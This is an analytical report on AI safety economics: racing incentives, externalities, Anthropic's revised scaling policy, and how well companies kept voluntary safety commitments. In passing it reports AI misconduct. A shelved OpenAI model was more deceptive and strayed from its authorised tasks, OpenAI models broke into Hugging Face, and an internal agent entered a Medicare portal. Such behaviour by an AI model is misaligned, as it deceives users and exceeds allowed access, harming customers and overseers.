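In Tsoy's game, the banks know how safe the model is when they negotiate the fee. Real buyers often lack this information, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, so the game probably overstates how much suppliers will do about faults that are hard to see.

Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that accident costs are small compared with the firms' earnings. In this game, more safety data never makes the model less useful, whereas users of real models complain about needless refusals.

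Most importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The game covers errors that happen often, cost little each time and become steadily rarer as the training data grow. A cyberattack on a power grid has none of these features. It might happen once or never, and the loss could exceed everything the supplier and the banks own. An attacker also looks for whatever the training missed, so we have no reason to expect quadrupling the data to halve the danger. The finding that the banks come within 5 per cent of the ideal therefore doesn't show how much the market would do to prevent a disaster.

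### When outsiders bear the harm

That 5 per cent also depends on Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which includes profits and what customers gain from their purchases, but not the direct harm that accidents do to anyone outside the companies. When a customer follows bad advice and loses her savings, her loss affects the total only if the bank pays a fine or loses business as a result.

The harm left out is an externality, a cost that the price doesn't reflect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, who is harmed but isn't a party to the sale.

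Tsoy adds direct harm to consumers in an appendix, and the same calculation applies to harm to strangers. If better training reduced this harm at the same rate as it reduces the banks' own accident costs, the total number of examples that is best for society would rise. The banks would still stop at 3,520, because the harm doesn't add to their own costs.

| Harm to others for each $1 of the banks' own accident costs | Best total for society | Share of it the banks provide |
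|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3,680 | 96% |
| $1 | 5,450 | 65% |
| $4 | 9,590 | 37% |
| $10 | 15,940 | 22% |

In the last row, the assistants have more than twice as many accidents as they would at the ideal level of safety. Competition between the banks brought them close to the ideal in the first row, but it doesn't narrow this gap, because no bank wins customers by protecting people who aren't customers. A legal minimum could close the gap, but a minimum of 3,000 examples would be useless, and even one of 5,000 would be far too low. The legislature would have to set the minimum well above what the companies choose, and to do that it would need some estimate of a harm that nobody pays for and few people record.

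More safety training isn't always better for society, because some harm would remain even with a perfectly trained model. When training lowers the banks' costs, they cut prices and sell more, and this remaining harm grows with their sales. If it is large enough, society may be better off with less safety training and less use of the AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar problem with security breaches. A company that ignores breach losses that fall on outsiders may deploy more AI than is good for society, even if it protects itself sensibly.

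Safety research also has an externality, in this case a positive one. In Tsoy's game, the supplier's training helps only its own customers, who pay for part of it. But a new method for making models safe also helps rival suppliers, who can copy it for free. Trout argues that these spillovers and the high cost of starting such research probably lead companies to do too little exploratory research. He adds that the mutual insurer he proposes would in effect be a joint research venture, because members would share the savings from one another's discoveries.

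## Does competition between AI companies raise or lower safety?

Competition between AI developers both raises and lowers safety. It spreads safeguards that are affordable and easy to see, but it weakens promises that would require a developer to stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic's record contains examples of both effects. It hoped in 2023 to start a "race to the top", and in 2026 it withdrew its most demanding promise because of what rivals might do.

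Anthropic (2026) takes the hopeful view that competition can raise safety. It says it expected its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling catastrophic risks, to encourage similar policies at other companies. These might become industry standards and later shape the law. Customers and staff could also put pressure on companies. Once one supplier shows the German bank its test results, the bank can ask every other supplier for theirs, and researchers can leave a careless employer for a more careful one.

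Amanda Askell and her co-authors described the opposite danger in 2019, a "race to the bottom" in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by not cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes them and shares the worry. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. OpenAI expresses the same fear in its charter, where it promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

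### One game with two outcomes

A simple game shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can test its next model fully or cut the tests short. Each developer that cuts its tests short adds a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins both companies. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the market.

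All the figures are invented, and the columns differ only in what happens when one developer cuts its tests and the other doesn't. In the first column, the one that cuts them reaches the market early and wins nine times in ten. In the second, customers find out about the cuts, and that developer wins only four times in ten.

| Choices | Average gain if speed wins (A / B) | Average gain if care wins (A / B) |
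|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | $50 billion / $50 billion | $50 billion / $50 billion |
| A cuts, B tests | $72 billion / $8 billion | $32 billion / $48 billion |
| Both cut | $32 billion / $32 billion | $32 billion / $32 billion |

If speed wins, each developer does better by cutting testing, whether or not its rival does. Both then end up with $32 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each by testing. If care wins, each does better by testing, whatever its rival does. When its rival tests, a developer gains by cutting testing only if that raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to more than 62.5 per cent.

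The two sides disagree mainly about what buyers notice and reward. Rude replies and leaked data fit the second column fairly well, while help with weapons belongs in the first because buyers rarely learn about it. Fear of disaster restrains the developers less than one might expect. Even if each developer that cut its tests added a 40 per cent chance of ruin, a developer facing a careful rival would still make $54 billion on average by cutting its tests, against $50 billion by testing. These figures exclude harm to anyone else, which neither developer takes into account.

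### How strong the motive to race must be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the motives in a model of three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at one destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chances of winning.

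Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calls that amount the hurdle. For a developer in the race, it is:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of receiving money later), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half:

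3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

If one rule set the same pace for all three developers, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 per cent, because nobody could gain a lead and the group would take into account all the danger it created. A racing developer takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the hurdle by 0.5 percentage points. The prize adds another 7.5 points. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes these motives. The 37-month figure comes from his formula for arrival dates.

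| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

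The prize looks like much the larger motive, but its share depends on whether it is removed before or after the uncounted danger. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the average would be 44 per cent, and the uncounted danger would matter more than the prize.

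The top row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the research share, and then solved for the value of κ that would make developers race that hard. He calculated how strong the lure of the prize would have to be, but did not measure how strong it is. His model also rules out a race to the top by assumption, because developers' payoffs don't include sales to customers, so no company can win business by being careful.

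Gan summarises two other models from 2026. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster as they advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder when they can't see each other's capabilities. Developers that underestimate the danger or hide their progress would therefore be the most likely to race. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts the industry toward speed.

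In Gan's model, each developer keeps its computing power when another joins, but the total risk rises. The chance of catastrophe would be 53 per cent with two developers and 81 per cent with four. This matters for cloud providers, whose investments help keep several developers near the front. Cloud providers also have less reason than developers to care who wins, since they can rent machines to all of them.

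The industry's latest joint promise doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

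Gan tests how more safety work would affect the chance of catastrophe without a common limit on developers' speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Developers would respond by racing harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. Adding the limit would reduce the chance to 4 per cent.

### Volunteers race for £2

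*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played technology companies racing each other. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

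Unsafe choices carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. That player could lose everything, and the probability rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, with at most a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

The results didn't match the researchers' predictions. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. In the 10 per cent group, which was added later, people chose it 64 per cent of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

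The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it 65 to 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis, a result that was barely statistically significant. In another version, the effect was smaller and not significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

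The players also had no customers, staff or regulators, and their Unsafe choices put only their own money at risk. Every group had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. It does suggest that people may plausibly respond to others' recklessness by being reckless themselves, even for small stakes. Whether company boards do the same has to be judged from what companies have done.

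### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company needed stricter filters and better protection against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy's central promise to pause development and release if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic changed many details in October 2024 but kept that promise.

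Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped it.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No general duty to pause; delay in two cases that depend on rivals |
| Standard | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Carry out Anthropic's own plans whatever rivals do; stricter measures become advice to the whole industry |
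| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Filters, access controls and security | The same or stronger |
| Plans for stronger models | Required safeguards, largely undefined for the highest levels | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic may change |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Some of the additions are real constraints. Anthropic must now disclose when it considers a model's risk high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors. But outside review is required only for models that could dramatically speed up research, and only if Anthropic has cut important information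 from the public report. None of its models met that description in February.

In the policy, Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says its tests were less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

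Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes the top level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also said that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

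Gan's model supports only part of this argument. If one of his three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-point drop is only 27 per cent of what a rule binding everyone would achieve, but it would help a great many people. The model leaves out Anthropic's other concern, that a developer who falls behind can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. It also assumes a particular size of prize. If the prize were smaller, rivals might speed up when one developer slowed slightly.

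Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would be expensive, though the problem had not yet arisen. The February policy describes a careful developer pausing while careless ones advance and says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, repeats the sentence. By contrast, the company kept the weapons safeguards, which it had managed to introduce "at reasonable costs".

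Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defends the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports his argument that the old rules also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure. The concern is serious because promising to stop at a certain test result gives everyone who runs the test a reason to hope for a different one.

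Gallagher, who writes for a group that tracks such policies, is more critical. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Its detailed policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could drop that policy's strongest promise eight weeks later without violating the framework it was legally required to follow.

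The new policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic refused, which put revenue at risk. There is no sign that the refusal and the new policy were connected, but the company resisted a customer in the same week that it yielded to the mere prospect of competition. A long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers.

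### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with three conditional ones. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary. Third, if one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

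None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it had always been free to do so. The old policy was valuable because it took away the choice not to pause.

Other developers have given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer 2025 framework, the company's use of its recommended measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

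Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker could lower standards step by step. Suppose OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to a level just above those of a careless newcomer, and a third developer then relaxed its safeguards to just above OpenAI's. Both would have followed their own rules, but the newcomer would in effect have set the standard for all three. The requirement to announce the change might slow this down, since no company wants to be the first to admit that it has relaxed its safeguards.

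Conditional promises can also support safety. In a simulation based on the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han included players who start with Safe and then copy their opponent's last move. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, this was the only stable strategy. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies were those that began with Unsafe. Copying also requires players to see their opponents' moves, and AI developers see much less of each other's safety work than the players saw of each other's moves.

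### Two developers that held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

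The delay must have cost OpenAI some sales in a very competitive autumn. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the German bank would not want one with access to its customers' accounts. OpenAI had told Australia about the Medicare breach only weeks earlier, so another rogue agent would have been especially damaging. The law may also have influenced the decision, since California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and the EU requires them to reduce severe risks.

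In October the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Developers compete on test scores, so Moonshot gave up a higher score it could have advertised. The sacrifice was modest, though, because the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so attackers still got a far more capable tool than before. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, which lets attackers try to train it on the material Moonshot left out.

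| Measure | Did a law require it? | Did it cost the company anything? | Did the company keep it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, May 2025 | Unclear: a general EU duty to reduce severe risks was due that August | Yes, an affordable amount | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No | Not yet | No |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Yes, a delayed release | Unknown: a successor came out within weeks |
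| Moonshot removing cyberattack material | None is known to have required it | A little | Too early to tell |

No entry clearly passes all three tests. OpenAI's decision is the strongest evidence that a leading developer will hold back a finished model when rivals are close behind, but the model's fault would also have hurt customers. A better test would be whether a developer holds back a model that works perfectly for its buyers but endangers other people.

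### What rivals copy and what they give up

Developers have copied written safety frameworks most readily. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its first policy. Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause, since the major American developers also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain frameworks. A framework is also easier to copy than to follow, and Gallagher describes cases in which OpenAI, Google and xAI appear to have departed from theirs.

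Some working safeguards have spread too. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 when their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some now use filters like Anthropic's. The spread of these filters is the best evidence for a race to the top, because customers rarely pay to protect other people. The filters also let a developer release its model on schedule. Blocking a few dangerous questions loses little business, and outsiders can check that a filter works by asking it such questions.

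Time for safety work is harder to protect from competition. Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by shortening its safety tests before release, though he gives no figures. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company tested for three weeks or six, so a company that takes six gets little credit for it and loses three weeks to its rivals. An open-ended pause would give rivals the most time. The most expensive security measures are also hard to protect, because a company has to pay for them long before anyone can tell whether they were needed.

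Developers could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes them wary. Felstead explains that a joint pause might look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that fear of an investigation may be enough to prevent useful cooperation. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on the question in 2024. Developers already cooperate in less sensitive ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, share some safety information.

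Thomas proposes that Congress turn the Forum into a body like FINRA, which writes and enforces binding rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms under government supervision. Every leading developer would have to join, and the body could set minimum testing periods and suspend models that broke the rules. No member could then gain by testing less. With perhaps a dozen powerful members, the body might write rules to suit them, so Thomas would add independent directors and give a government agency the final say. Developers such as Moonshot would still be outside the body, and anyone can download Moonshot's models.

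## Have AI companies kept promises that no law enforced?

AI companies have kept roughly half of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023, judging by what they have published. They did well on promises that cost little or helped them sell models, but badly on promises to run demanding tests, publish the results or share information with the government. Several signed new pledges in autumn 2026, again with no penalties for breaking them.

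### Eight promises and thirty marks

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. The scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so the scores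 involve a good deal of judgement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise of "protecting children".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Google scored 77 per cent, Microsoft 73 and Amazon 67. The table groups the researchers' marks by commitment.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
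|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Research and reduce risks to society | 55% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Test models by simulated attack | 35% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change, and teach people about it | 35% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
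| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The top result, for labelling, is inflated because eight of the companies made no audio or image models and received the marks anyway. Without those 32 marks, the overall average falls from 53 to 50 per cent. The eight companies that made such models still scored 84 per cent on labelling, higher than the average for any other commitment.

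The lowest average, for protecting weights (the files that make up a trained model), is uncertain for another reason. It is 17 per cent in the paper's summary and 23 per cent in its results section, though it is the lowest either way. The difference equals three marks that are in the detailed scores but not in the summary, all for Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Unlike Google and Inflection, Microsoft and Amazon received no credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. No other company received it either. To qualify, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Microsoft's 2026 report is still unclear about its team's authority.

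The researchers scored each company as a developer, based on its flagship model or system, and the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available. A cloud provider could therefore keep all eight promises without checking any models that other companies had placed in its catalogue. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments for specific companies or specific roles in the supply chain.

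### What silence does to the scores

The researchers gave a company zero whenever they found no evidence that it had kept a promise, so the scores don't distinguish a company that kept a promise without publicizing it from one that broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

The problem is probably worst for model weights. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it would be odd if 11 of the 16 companies did nothing to protect them. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, and others may not want to reveal their security measures to attackers. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three marks by describing their protections in general terms, so the others could probably disclose something too.

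Public reporting is a fairer test, because a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise. The companies' average score on public reporting was 64 per cent.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues accepted a company's own documents as proof, and gave credit for a good step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the mark for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even by this standard, the researchers gave Meta no credit for "sharing information" that it had only published. They also rejected Salesforce's claim to have rewarded people for finding flaws, because its reward programme didn't explicitly cover the company's AI.

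The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69 per cent, and the September signatories 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, and the researchers suspect that the promises were a better fit for what the early signatories' businesses already did. If so, the early signatories' scores are high partly because they promised things they were going to do anyway.

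### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

If companies keep the promises that serve their business, they should score high wherever safety helps sales or protects their property. The evidence across the eight commitments is mixed. Protecting model weights is clearly good for business, yet it has the lowest score. Paying outsiders to report flaws is a cheap way to find them, yet it has the second lowest. Companies may score low on weights because they don't disclose how they protect them. Nondisclosure is unlikely to explain the low score on rewards, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has every reason to advertise what it pays.

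Comparing promises within a single commitment is more informative, because the companies had similar reasons to publish or stay silent about each of them.

| Commitment | Promises that many companies kept | Promises that few companies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on models | Describe what the model can do (16 of 16); list forbidden uses (15) | Publish safety evaluations (5); publish results of simulated attacks (5) |
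| Share information about risks | Join a forum (16) | Join one that shares information on risks (7); share information with the government (2) |
| Test models by simulated attack | Use outside testers (8); use own staff (7) | Cover all the dangers named in the commitment (2) |
| Research and reduce risks to society | Do AI safety research (12) | Empower safety teams (2) |

The reporting promises are the best evidence for the commercial explanation. Companies averaged 86 per cent on the four promises to describe a model's abilities, limits, and proper and improper uses, but 35 per cent on the three promises to report on safety tests, simulated attacks and risks to society. Microsoft failed to meet two of those three promises, and Amazon and Google failed to meet one each. Every company described its model's abilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Listing forbidden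 uses also helps a company, because the company can then blame customers who ignore the list.

Companies scored lower on information-sharing promises that required more of them. All 16 got credit for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Fewer than half belonged to a forum that shared sensitive information about risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the three large cloud providers, had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

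Cost would explain much of this equally well, since a safety evaluation takes specialists and computing power, while a lawyer can write a list of forbidden uses in an afternoon. Some of the neglected promises were also harder to satisfy. Amazon tested its models for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but did not get the mark for covering every named danger because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of giving a model tools.

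The scores don't distinguish promises that are profitable to keep from those that merely cost little. Neither kind is much evidence that companies will go beyond the law at their own expense. Safety research is a partial exception because it costs money and 12 companies earned credit for it, but the researchers set a low bar for that credit.

### The record since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index covers part of the period since that study. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five companies completed. Of the three large cloud providers, Axios names only Google, through Google DeepMind.

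Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which they called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision was one example.

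Critics could object that the index's grades reflect the views of the institute and its reviewers. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its reviewers include prominent researchers who share its fears, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A reviewer who thought the danger was small might have given Anthropic a B+. The objection applies less to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing an old policy with its replacement.

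Mistral replied that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It argued that customers decide how to adapt and run its models and can add the controls they need, so its own safeguards are a weaker guide to the final product. This is a fair point when the customer is a bank, but it is less reassuring when the user is a criminal, who can leave those controls out.

Not answering the survey may have affected companies' results here too. Three of the four companies that didn't answer failed, and none of the five that answered did. Those that didn't answer may have lost marks for what they didn't disclose, or careless companies may be less willing to answer questions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took the rise in participation as a sign that companies care. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and four of the companies had loosened the promise that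 would cost them the most to keep.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In late September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

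Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor both the training and use of their models, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. They also promised to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems. Besides the internal checks and outside audits, an independent committee of each company's board must review progress reports.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Companies are more likely to sign a pledge that one of them wrote, and probably less likely to find it demanding.

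Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, and apparently neither has joined since. Their reasons are unclear. Nvidia took part even though it mainly sells chips, so participation evidently wasn't limited to leading model developers. Microsoft signed a different safety pledge six weeks later, so a general dislike of such pledges is unlikely to explain why it didn't sign this one.

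The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for outside assessment, but it sets no timetable. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked who would deal with harmful uses of AI, the president named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

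Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Two weeks earlier, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find a model's faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted common standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix what testers find. The accord has no penalty for a company that fails to act on its auditor's report.

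The promise to give an internal team enough power matters because the team can check every control and still fail if the people in charge of the launch don't have to listen. Companies have made this promise before. Five of the six signatories also signed the 2023 commitments, and of those five only Google had earned the mark for empowering its safety staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before those models broke into Hugging Face. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing.

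### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, and left the declaration open to others. A day later the Dutch government's list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Both lists include Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Amazon. The United States and China did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

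The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits frontier developers to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would have been relevant to the internal OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

Other promises are looser. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently allows no independent evaluation could read this as permission to continue. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

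The declaration's signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Where those standards are law, this is only a promise to obey the law, but it could go further where an authority recognises a voluntary standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk.

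The declaration, too, places few duties on companies that host AI models. It holds everyone in the AI industry responsible according to their role, but its detailed duties are for developers of frontier models. It acknowledges the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open models, but doesn't require companies that host these models to do anything about it.

| Pledge | Large cloud providers that signed | Who checks | What follows a breach |
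|---|---|---|---|
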